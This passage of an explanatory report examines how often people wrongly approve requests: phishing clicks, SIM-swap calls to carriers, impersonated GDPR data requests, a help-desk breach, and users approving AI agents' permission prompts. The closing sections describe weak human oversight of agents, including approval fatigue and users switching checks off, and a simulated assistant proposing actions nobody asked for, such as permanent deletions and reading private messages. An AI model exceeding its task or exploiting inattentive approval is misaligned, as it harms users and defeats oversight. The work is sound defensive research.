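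The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and probably a cautious one. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 employees of a university. Employees clicked on 20.0% of emails when they had clicked on the previous one, and on 9.3% when they had not. For yes-or-no outcomes with a stable overall rate, the correlation equals the difference between these two percentages, or about 0.11. With that value, the 238 decisions would be worth about 143 independent ones. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations between members of the same group at 0 to 0.20, though with a wide range. Testers who send each approver several requests can estimate ρ from their own results.

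Decisions can cluster around requests as well as people. Rozema and Davis tested 12,511 employees with only 19 templates, or about 658 employees per template. If responses to the same template have a correlation of even 0.01, the design effect is about 7.6, and the sample is worth about 1,650 independent decisions for predicting clicks on other emails. This may be one reason studies disagree about whether difficulty grades predict behaviour, since a few unusually effective or ineffective templates could change the average for a whole grade. A test with hundreds of approvers and a single script gives a precise rate for that script but very little information about other scripts.

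### Repeated attempts and uneven staff

A rate of 5% per request may sound acceptable, but attackers can often ask again. The earlier formula for at least one success among n approvers also applies to k independent tries:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 5% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 64%. However, tries on one person are less likely to be independent than tries on different people. An approver who has just refused a strange export may check the next one more carefully, or she may approve it because she is tired of arguing.

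Differences between approvers also matter. Imagine one company in which everyone grants 10% of bad requests, and another in which a tenth of the staff grant all of them and the rest grant none. If each approver gets a single planted request, both companies will have a wrongful approval rate of about 10%.

| Staff | One try on a random approver | Five tries on the same random approver | One try on each of five random approvers |
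|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone errs 10% of the time | 10% | 41% | 41% |
| A tenth always err | 10% | 10% | 41% |

In the second company, someone who refuses once will always refuse, so an attacker gains nothing by calling that person again. The attacker does much better by calling other people, and best by finding out who always says yes.

Real staff are presumably somewhere in between. If pᵢ is the rate for approver i, the chance of success against one randomly chosen person is

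1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)^k

Suppose the individual rates average 10%, follow a beta distribution, and vary enough to produce the 0.11 correlation found in the university's emails. Then at least one of five tries on the same person would succeed about 35% of the time.

Testers can distinguish the two companies by sending each approver a second bad request. At the first company, people who granted one bad request are no more likely than their colleagues to grant another, but at the second they always do. The first company therefore needs a better approval process for everyone, while the second could take approval rights away from a few people or give them more support.

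Failing a test may change what someone does next, however, so repeated errors do not prove a stable trait. Hydari and colleagues attribute most repeat clicking to lasting differences between employees, but they also estimate that clicking once and seeing the training page that follows raises the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The raw gap between employees who had clicked before and those who had not was 10.8 points, so how much each explanation contributes remains quite uncertain.

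### When bad requests are rare

The number of bad requests in a test can change how approvers treat each request. In signal detection terms, it may affect their sensitivity (d′), which is how well they tell bad requests from good ones, or only their criterion (c), which is how suspicious a request must look before they refuse it. An approver with a d′ of 2 and no bias either way grants 16% of bad requests and refuses 16% of good ones. If she becomes readier to approve, so that c rises from 0 to 1, she grants 50% of bad requests and refuses 2% of good ones, although her sensitivity hasn't changed.

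In the email experiment reported in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants trashed 66% of phishing emails and 22% of genuine ones. If we count trashing as refusal, these group averages give a d′ of about 1.2. Participants who rejected more phishing emails tended to accept fewer genuine ones (r = −0.29), as we would expect if people differ in how suspicious they are as well as in skill.

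In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the prevalence effect. The difference was larger in a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players missed 8% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 73% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

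In visual search, most of the effect comes from a shift in people's criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards answering "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

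An approver can make such a shift without being careless. Under the threshold formula in the first section, the rarer bad requests are, the stronger the evidence she should require before refusing a request. If one request in a hundred is bad, and all mistakes are equally harmful, the best policy for an approver with a d′ of 2 is to grant about 90% of the bad ones. That policy is disastrous for an irreversible export, where a wrongful approval does far more harm than a delay. But an approver learns from her daily work how rare bad requests are, and she may never see the damage one can do.

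*Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested this effect with email. Each participant handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job involving sensitive personal information, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed. Each participant in that group saw only 3 attacks, compared with 60 in the 20% group, so the individual scores must have been imprecise. The result also suggests that people may become worse at catching attacks as spam filters and other automatic defences let fewer through.

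Later experiments support the result for email but not the explanation from visual search. In *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, Sarno and Neider (2021) asked people to classify emails as phishing or legitimate and found that rare phishing could reduce their sensitivity, or ability to tell the two apart. Participants performed close to chance throughout, and a heavy email load reduced accuracy when half of the emails were phishing. If rarity only shifts approvers' criterion toward approval, an employer can correct the shift, for instance by telling them to refuse any export without a contract on file. If rarity also reduces sensitivity, a stricter criterion will cause more false refusals than before.

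The prevalence effect could also be smaller at approval gates. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more in experiments with feedback on every answer, which approvers seldom get. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even start to count more items as bad when bad ones become rare. On balance, the prevalence effect probably applies to approvers, but laboratory search tasks are not a reliable guide to its size.

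If it does apply, a test full of attacks will overstate how well approvers perform. In the example from the first section, testers mixed 40 planted requests with 200 legitimate ones, so one request in six was bad. If the real figure is one in a thousand, approvers who did well in the test may do much worse in their ordinary work. Testers can reduce this problem by planting requests rarely, but at a rate of 1%, planting 40 means waiting for 4,000 requests. A one-off audit usually can't wait that long, which is another reason to plant requests continuously.

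Planted requests can also improve the behaviour they measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among similar shapes. In one condition, they spread 50 extra targets, each followed by feedback, through 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which contained a target. The students then found more of the ordinary targets, with almost no increase in false alarms. Airports do something similar by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags.

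However, the benefit depended on how similar the extra targets were to the original ones. When Becker and colleagues used two kinds of target, people improved more on the kind that appeared more often among the extra ones. Eye tracking suggested that they had learned which features to look for rather than to search more thoroughly. A data manager who regularly gets planted requests with a missing contract may therefore become very good at checking contracts but no better at noticing a changed destination address. Her score on the planted requests would then overstate how well she catches other deceptions.

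### From a rate to a risk estimate

The approver's decision is usually only one step in an attack. An attack tree is a diagram that breaks the attacker's goal down into steps. At an AND gate, every step must succeed, so analysts multiply the probabilities of success. At an OR gate, one success is enough, so they multiply the probabilities of failure and subtract the result from one. These simple formulas assume that the steps are independent.

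Suppose an attacker wants the retailer's customer records. One route is to find out who approves exports and send a convincing request (50% probability), get the approval (15%), and receive the data before anyone stops the transfer (80%). This route has a 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.8 = 6% chance of success. If another route, through a stolen login, has a 3% chance, the attacker's overall chance is 1 − 0.94 × 0.97, or 8.8%. Replacing the 15% with the two ends of the Wilson interval for 6 of 40 gives an overall chance between 5.7% and 14%, so analysts should carry the interval through the calculation.

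The arithmetic is easy once every step in an attack tree has a value. But analysts often have data for only some of the basic steps, which makes it very difficult to assign reliable values to all of them (Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues, 2018). A measured wrongful approval rate supplies one missing value, provided that the requests tested match the attack in the tree. A rate measured with clumsy requests, for example, doesn't belong in a tree that describes a well-researched one. Analysts also can't simply multiply the rates of two approvers, because both may fail for the same reason.

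Persuasion is also difficult to express with AND and OR gates, because an attacker may combine several kinds of pressure in one request and use more of one than another. In *Regression nodes*, Bullée and colleagues add a new kind of node to the tree that contains a regression equation from a social engineering experiment. The equation gives a probability of success for each combination of persuasion techniques.

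A made-up equation shows the difference. Suppose a plain request succeeds 5% of the time and

log-odds of approval = −2.94 + 1.5 × authority + 1.0 × urgency

where authority and urgency are each 1 if the request uses them and 0 if not. Authority alone raises the probability to 19%, urgency alone to 13%, and both together to 39%. An AND gate would combine the two separate figures into 2%, as if the attacker had to persuade the approver twice. An OR gate would give 29%, as if the attacker had made two separate attempts. Neither describes a single message from an impatient director. The equation does, though it has the same limitation as any other measured rate and applies only to people and requests like those in the experiment.

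### Fixed scripts and attackers who adapt

Testers repeat a script so that they can compare approvers, but a real attacker has no reason to keep using a story that fails. If the attacker can choose from a set of stories that includes the testers' script, the best story in the set must succeed at least as often as the script does. The script's success rate is therefore a lower bound on what a capable attacker can achieve.

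A measured rate can be much lower than a real attacker's success rate. If the testers in *Eyes on the Phish(er)* had sent only the email about credit cards, they would have reported a rate of 30%, while an attacker who pretended to be a known sender would have succeeded 88% of the time. An attacker who did not know which story worked best could have sent all four emails, and only one of the 57 participants with a light workload resisted them all. Refusals can also give the attacker information. If the data manager refuses an export because the request has no contract number, the next caller will probably provide one.

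The bound holds only if a real attacker can carry out the script as well as the testers did, which may not be true if the testers used inside knowledge. It also requires approvers to be no more careful in real work than in the test, but they may well be less careful in a test where approving carries no risk for them. Because the measured rate has sampling error, the retailer's cautious lower bound is 7%, the bottom of the interval, rather than 15%.

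To get closer to what an adaptive attacker could do, testers can try several scripts and report the worst result as well as the average. But the worst result from several small samples is partly due to chance. If ten scripts all have a true success rate of 10%, and testers try each one 20 times, the most successful will on average show a success rate of about 21%. Testers should repeat that script with approvers who haven't seen it before reporting its rate.

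## How often do help desks, phone agents and data offices grant false requests?

People who handle requests by phone or email should find out who is asking before they do anything irreversible. The most detailed evidence on whether they do comes from an audit of American mobile carriers. For *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020) had research assistants phone five carriers and ask them to move a customer's number to a new SIM card, the chip that links a phone to its number. This is called a SIM swap, and a criminal who gets one receives the victim's calls and texts, including the login codes that banks and websites send. Staff granted 39 of the 50 requests.

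### Fifty calls to mobile carriers

The researchers invented ten identities and opened a prepaid account for each at AT&T, T-Mobile, Verizon, Tracfone and US Mobile. They used every account for at least a week to build a history of calls and texts. Between May and July 2019, the assistants called customer service from a different phone, said their SIM card seemed faulty, and asked to switch to a new card they had with them. The researchers owned all the accounts, so nobody lost a number. After each success, they made test calls on both phones to confirm that the service had moved.

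The simulated attacker was deliberately weak. The callers began with only the victim's name and phone number. When they couldn't answer a question, they said they had forgotten or gave a wrong answer. They didn't disguise the number they were calling from or ask for a manager. Staff approved the swap in these cases:

| Carrier | Requests granted | After a question about recent calls | After a question about the last payment | Without any correct answer |
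|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 of 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| T-Mobile | 10 of 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Verizon | 10 of 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Tracfone | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| US Mobile | 3 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

With only ten calls per carrier, the gap between Tracfone and US Mobile could easily be due to chance.

Lee and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what real attackers could achieve, because a real attacker could prepare better and push harder. That is mostly fair, but one part of the test was easier than a real attack. The attacker could answer some of the questions about recent calls only if the victim had phoned a number the attacker knew. In the test, the same assistant played both attacker and victim and could make that call, but a real victim might not.

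The audit's result also became a national statistic that the data can't support. The project page quotes Jessica Rosenworcel, then acting head of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, as saying that "four out of five SIM swap attempts in the United States are successful". The audit found that 78% of calls succeeded when callers used one script and divided the calls equally among five carriers. All 50 accounts were prepaid, and prepaid plans made up only 21% of US wireless connections. The researchers later tried one monthly-billed account at each of the three largest carriers and found tentative signs of stronger checks, but three accounts are too few to give a rate.

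### Weak procedures and skipped procedures

In 30 of the 39 successful calls, the agent approved the swap after the caller answered a question correctly, so the procedure itself was too weak. In the other nine, the agent approved the swap even though the caller never answered anything correctly.

At AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, the caller could always pass one of the checks, so even an agent who followed the rules perfectly would have moved the number. The 100% rate therefore reflects the carriers' procedures and is weak evidence of how careful their staff were. At Tracfone and US Mobile, agents never asked a question that the caller could answer, so they should have refused all 20 requests. They granted 9, or 45%, which is the audit's closest measure of how often agents themselves wrongly approve requests.

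The two carriers whose agents skipped the checks still had the better overall results, because their questions were harder for this attacker, who knew almost nothing about the victim. But most of the answers were in public records, so a caller who had looked them up would probably have succeeded much more often.

Agents also gave answers away. An AT&T agent told the caller the month of the last payment, let the caller guess the day, and said whether the guesses were getting closer. In eight instances, US Mobile agents revealed some or all of the billing address, part of the email address, or parts of both. They offered these details as hints and said the caller would pass after remembering the rest. This looks more like an effort to help a forgetful customer, which is normally a phone agent's job, than like carelessness.

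The carriers' software made both kinds of mistake possible. Agents could see the answers before verifying the caller, and they could complete the swap without recording a successful check. Lee and colleagues recommend better training, but they say it isn't enough without technical safeguards. If the system hides the answers and blocks the swap until the caller passes the check, an agent who forgets it can't approve the request.

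### Why personal questions make poor identity checks

In a knowledge-based identity check, the caller must give a fact that the real customer should know and an impostor shouldn't. The carriers asked for facts that an impostor could obtain or guess. Addresses and dates of birth are often public, and data brokers sell them. Malicious phone apps can read the serial numbers of some phones and SIM cards. Security questions have a more basic problem, since answers people can remember are often ones others can guess.

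Lee and colleagues showed that questions about recent activity can be less safe than questions about fixed or public facts, because an outsider can create the right answer. Most of the carriers accepted payments on an account from anyone, and a stranger can add to a customer's call history by phoning the customer. A correct answer about a recent payment or call therefore doesn't prove that the caller is the customer.

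For more than a decade, FCC rules had barred carriers from using readily available biographical details or account information to authenticate a customer who asked for call records. Some carriers in the audit still used such information to authenticate SIM swaps, although taking over a number can do far more damage than obtaining a list of calls.

Four of the five carriers already had a better check, a PIN or password, and asked for it first when they used it. But a caller who failed could try another question, and one correct answer was enough, no matter how many the caller had already got wrong.

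Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a carrier has three questions. An impostor can answer them with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 90%, and the real customer with probabilities of 80%, 90% and 95%. If the answers are independent, the results depend heavily on the rule for combining them:

| Rule | Impostor passes | Real customer passes |
|---|---|---|
| First question only | 1% | 80% |
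| Any one correct answer | 91% | 99.9% |
| All three correct answers | 0.045% | 68% |

If a carrier accepts any one correct answer out of three, it almost never refuses a real customer, but an impostor is slightly more likely to pass than if the carrier asked only the easiest question. Requiring all three answers keeps impostors out but also turns away about a third of real customers. A carrier whose callers are mostly honest people who have forgotten their PINs will feel pressure to require only one answer. The audit did not measure how many of those callers a stricter rule would turn away.

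Carriers can avoid choosing between these rules. Lee and colleagues suggest that after a failed check, a carrier could delay the swap for 24 hours and notify the customer by text or email. A genuine customer with a faulty SIM would have to wait a day, but a victim would have time to object, provided that the message goes somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

The harm an attacker can do with a stolen phone number also depends on other companies' security. The researchers examined 145 websites that used text messages to confirm logins and found 17 where a SIM swap alone could give someone control of an account, because a text message could also reset the password. In the conference version of their paper, they report that nine of the 17 companies had left the weakness in place despite their warnings. An agent who moves a phone number may therefore unknowingly give an attacker access to an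 email or payment account.

### What changed after the audit

Lee and colleagues notified the carriers in July 2019. In January 2020 T-Mobile told them that it had stopped using call records to identify customers. The change blocked the method that had worked in all ten T-Mobile calls, but only new calls could show whether another method would still work.

The FCC began work on new rules in 2021 and adopted them in November 2023, citing the research more than 50 times by the researchers' count. *Protecting Consumers from SIM-Swap and Port-Out Fraud* (2023) requires carriers to use secure methods, reasonably designed to confirm a customer's identity, before they change a SIM. Carriers must review those methods at least once a year, have a process for failed checks, notify customers of a request before carrying it out, and let customers lock their accounts against changes. They must also keep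 staff from seeing protected customer information until the caller has passed the check. The rules cover both prepaid and monthly-billed customers.

The FCC chose not to prescribe particular checks because it feared that a fixed list would soon become obsolete, help criminals and discourage carriers from developing better ones. It also noted that the vast majority of SIM requests are legitimate and that a customer who loses service may be unable to call for help in an emergency. These are good reasons for flexibility, but the rule requires "secure" checks without specifying an error rate, much as the EU's AI Act does with "effective" oversight. Carriers must keep records of SIM requests and the checks they used, but the FCC declined to make them report the figures regularly, so outsiders cannot easily learn whether the checks work.

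The FCC originally gave carriers six months to comply with the rules because it considered the fraud urgent. But in July 2024 it waived the compliance date for all the rules until the White House budget office had reviewed their paperwork requirements, according to TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024). Commsrisk's *Delay of New US Rules to Prevent SIM Swap and Port-Out Frauds*, a trade commentary, attributes the delay mainly to the slow review.

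*T-Mobile says it's winning the fight against SIM swap attacks* (Keverenge, 2026) reports the company's claim that successful SIM swap attacks on its customers have fallen by more than 99% since 2022. T-Mobile credits tighter identity checks, biometric verification and account locks. A fall that large is probably not just noise, but nobody outside the company can check it without the underlying counts. The figure also doesn't show how often agents approve false requests, because attempts may have fallen too. If successes fell from 1,000 to 10 while attempts fell from 10,000 to 100, the success rate would still be 10%. T-Mobile also restored self-service SIM transfers through its app in 2025, so some requests may no longer reach an agent.

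### Requests for other people's data

Data offices also have to tell genuine requests from false ones, and they may break the law if they refuse a genuine one. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them. An officer who grants a false request may send somebody's records to a stranger.

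*Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* (2022) divides the identity check into establishing who the requester is and confirming that the data is about that person. An organization can easily do the first without the second. For example, a passport may prove that the requester is called Anna Novak, but a retailer that knows its customer only by an email address and order history has nothing to compare the passport with.

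In 2019 James Pavur and Casey Knerr sent about 150 organisations requests for personal data in the name of Pavur's fiancée, with her consent. Of the 83 that held data about her, 24% released it without verifying who was asking. Another 16% asked for identification that would have been easy to forge, which Pavur did not provide, and 39% asked for strong proof of identity. The rest mostly ignored the request or wrongly said they had no data, though a few said they had deleted everything about her. An impostor willing to forge a document might have obtained data from as many as 40% of the 83.

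Mariano Di Martino and colleagues did use forged documents that year, along with information from social media and other public sources. They posed as other people and asked 55 organisations for those people's data, and 15 of them (27%) gave full access. The records included financial transactions and location histories. Where staff asked for a document and received a convincing fake, they, like the agents at the three largest carriers, had followed a procedure that couldn't establish who was asking.

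The later figures are lower. *GDPR* (2020), a study of access requests to websites around the world, found that 8.9% of the organisations disclosed personal data regardless of who was asking. *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* cites a study in which 334 requests led 58 organisations (17%) to send data without verification. Both figures may come from the same set of requests under different definitions, so they are not safe to treat as independent evidence.

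The range from 9% to 27% doesn't show that data offices improved, because the studies used different denominators. An organisation that holds no data about the person can't release any, however careless its staff. If Pavur and Knerr had divided their 20 or so releases by all 150 organisations contacted, their rate would have been 13% instead of 24%. Forged documents would probably also raise the success rate. None of the headline rates comes with a matching rate of false refusals.

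These percentages are also shares of organisations, not of decisions. Each office received only one request, so the same result could come from a few offices that always release data or many that sometimes do. The 2020 study gives reason to expect some inconsistency within an office, because the same organisation could send different amounts of data depending on whether the request relied on the right of access or the related right to data portability, which lets people move their data to another service.

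### Password resets at corporate help desks

A company's IT help desk can give an impostor access to far more than one customer's records, yet published error rates for help desks are hard to find. The Bank of England's review of financial firms doesn't give any. Individual testers' stories can't substitute for these rates, and a success rate from a company that sells such tests means little unless the company discloses how many calls it made, which staff it called and when it stopped trying.

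The design of the SIM-swap audit would suit help desks. An employer could create accounts for ten invented employees, give the accounts no access to anything valuable, and have testers ask for password resets without the required proof. Other testers could make the same requests with the proof, to measure how often the help desk wrongly refuses. The SIM-swap audit did not measure this.

Without such tests, much of the public evidence comes from incidents. One of the most detailed is the August 2023 cyberattack on Clorox, the American household products company. The IT services company Cognizant ran Clorox's employee help desk from 2013 to 2023. Its contract required agents to verify callers with Clorox's own identity system and to notify the relevant people after a reset, according to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification*. Clorox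 alleges that a criminal posing as an employee got past the identity checks twice in one day, and that agents gave out passwords and reset multi-factor authentication, which requires users to give further proof of identity besides a password.

Clorox's complaint includes partial transcripts of three calls. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that in one call, the caller says he can't connect because he has no password, and the agent offers to provide it. The transcripts allegedly show that agents did not verify the caller's identity, for example by asking for an employee number or a manager's name. Clorox says it had given the agents simple procedures and told them never to reset a password without authenticating the caller, according to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025).

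Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. In CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, a Cognizant spokesman blames Clorox's "inept" internal security for failing to limit the attack. The two companies could both be partly right, because a password reset is one step in an attack and later defences can also fail.

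Clorox sued Cognizant for breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. In March 2026 a California judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim but let most of the $380 million case continue, according to *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026). The ruling doesn't establish that Clorox's version of events is true.

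If that version is true, the agents skipped the procedure, like those who moved phone numbers without a correct answer. If they had followed it by asking only for a manager's name, the criminal might still have obtained the passwords, because a prepared caller could have found that name on a professional networking site. Clorox would then have had a harder time blaming the help desk.

### What an incident can't tell a help desk

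The Clorox attack shows that a phone call can be enough to obtain a password and that the consequences can be enormous. It doesn't provide a wrongful approval rate, because nobody has published how many impostors called the help desk and failed. Agents may have refused 500 other false requests over the ten years of the contract, or they may never have received any others, and the news reports would look the same either way. Successful attacks also come to light far more often than failed ones, since a caller who hangs up when asked for his employee number causes no outage or lawsuit.

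Incidents are more useful for deciding how strict a help desk should be, but even there they can mislead. The threshold formula from the first section depends on how rare bad requests are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose one reset request in 100,000 comes from an impostor, and granting a genuine request saves $100 in working time. If every wrongful reset cost $380 million, the threshold would be about 0.026, and the agent should grant a reset only when the evidence favours a genuine caller by at least 38 to 1.

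Most wrongful resets presumably cost much less, because the account has few privileges or another defence stops the intruder. If only one in a hundred led to a loss of that size and the others cost nothing, the average loss would be $3.8 million and the threshold would rise to about 2.6. The agent should then refuse only when the evidence favours an impostor by more than 2.6 to 1. The right policy would change from demanding strong proof from everyone to giving most callers the benefit of the doubt. The Clorox case doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth. A company could narrow the range by setting different checks for different accounts, such as a quick reset for an intern's email and a much stricter check for an administrator who can change the whole network.

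## How often do people approve dangerous actions proposed by an AI agent?

A phone agent can hear the caller and ask questions, but someone supervising an AI agent usually gets only a short on-screen prompt to allow or refuse an action, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Programmers who use these agents may see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, and the prompts work as a safeguard only if the programmers read them.

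Many people say they don't read an AI agent's permission requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about these requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default (some gave more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. In the much smaller *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully. People may well overstate how careful they are in surveys, so tests are better evidence.

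### One dangerous command in a coding session

For an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in which an AI agent asked for permission before it acted. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text was different.

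Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The other 910 approved, a wrongful approval rate of 86%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the other two figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refuses | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 |

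People here rarely caught the subtle cases that the classifier missed. They refused 5% of the commands it allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

It is unclear whether the test made people look better or worse than they are. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a deleted file wouldn't have hurt them, while refusing a prompt might have delayed a job they wanted to finish. A programmer with a live database has more reason to be careful. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. We also don't know how many testers could recognise a dangerous command. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but the caption of its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, calls them "paid developers". Someone who can't read shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly, won't spot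 a dangerous one even by checking carefully.

Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so their 143 refusals are difficult to interpret. If they also refused 13.6% of harmless prompts, their d′ would be 0, no better than refusing at random. If they refused 3%, the rate at which people refuse prompts from Anthropic's coding agent in ordinary use, their d′ would be about 0.8, which is still poor.

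The company also had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, which appeared in an announcement that automatic review would replace manual approval as the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on several plans. A low score for people makes that change look sensible. The true rate could be well below 86% and still be worrying, but the choice of commands matters, and the article doesn't list them. Willison accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He wanted more independent confirmation of a separate claim, that automatic review resists malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

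### Approval fatigue

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is one of the few direct measurements of approval fatigue in people who supervise AI agents. Fatigue explains only a small part of why the testers approved dangerous commands, because they already approved about 83% of them early in a session.

The testers may have become tired, or they may have learned from fifty harmless prompts to expect more of the same, which would be the prevalence effect. The people who reached fifty prompts may also have been quick clickers from the start. We can't rule out that last explanation, because Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous command. The cause matters because a break would help a tired approver but wouldn't change what she has learned about how rare dangerous prompts are.

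Some people also decide that careful reading isn't worth the time. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that the prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". About 77% of the people they surveyed said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That would be a reasonable way to divide their attention if they can recognise those requests at a glance.

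Mitchell and colleagues argue that relying on automation also gradually erodes people's ability to oversee it. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Someone who lets an agent write all her code, for example, may lose the skill she needs to judge its commands. Much of their evidence comes from other uses of AI and automation, not approval prompts, and a single-session experiment can't detect such a gradual change.

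An approver with limited attention may stop fewer dangerous actions when she is asked about more actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) explores this idea with a simulated reviewer who tires, and leaves a study of real reviewers for later. Anthropic's figures allow a rough illustration. Suppose an approver reviews every action and, after so many prompts, refuses only 5% of the dangerous ones. If she instead reviews only actions such as deletions and payments, she sees 60% of the dangerous actions but, with few prompts, refuses 17% of those. She then stops about 10% of all dangerous actions, twice as many as when she reviews everything. The 60% is invented, but selective review stops more dangerous actions as long as it covers more than about 30% of them.

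### What a 97% approval rate can tell

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Most of these prompts were probably harmless, so the figures don't measure how often people wrongly approve actions, and they don't prove carelessness.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. Anthropic takes the contrast with individual commands as a sign that approving commands has become a habit. That may be right, but the two decisions also differ in other ways. A user can reject a plan just because she prefers a different approach, but she has no such reason to reject a command to list the files in a folder.

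The approval rate also leaves out every action that runs without a prompt. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users gave the agent more freedom. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the safer alternative, a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools, takes a lot of work to maintain because each new capability needs configuring.

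*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for a proper decision. A few reports involved both.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm. Of the sessions where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a severely harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions under automatic review. But users chose which mode to use and may have used each for different tasks, so the difference may not be due to the method of approval.

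A programmer who approves actions without reading them may have other safeguards. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. Someone who works on a copy and reads every change before it goes live can approve a file edit unread with little risk. Approving a payment or a permanent deletion unread is riskier, because a later review comes too late to stop it.

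### Actions that nobody argued for

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. The user's goals required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for.

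Yan compared three designs. In one, 34 people decided on every action. In another, a model let eight actions through and asked 44 people about the remaining ten, including all seven excessive ones. In the last, 35 people first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The table gives the share of prompts for each excessive action that people approved:

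| Action beyond the task | Approval of every action | Model screens first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
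| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who decided on every action did much better than Anthropic's testers. They approved 40.3% of the excessive actions and refused only about 6% of the required ones, which gives the group a d′ of about 1.8. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might be glad that the assistant called the airport. Excluding that action, they approved 32% of the excessive actions.

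The prompts described these actions in plain language without recommending them, and Anthropic's experiment changed only the text of a command, so both provide a baseline for approval without persuasion. Even so, about a third of the people who decided on every action let the assistant permanently delete an old record they had never asked it to touch.

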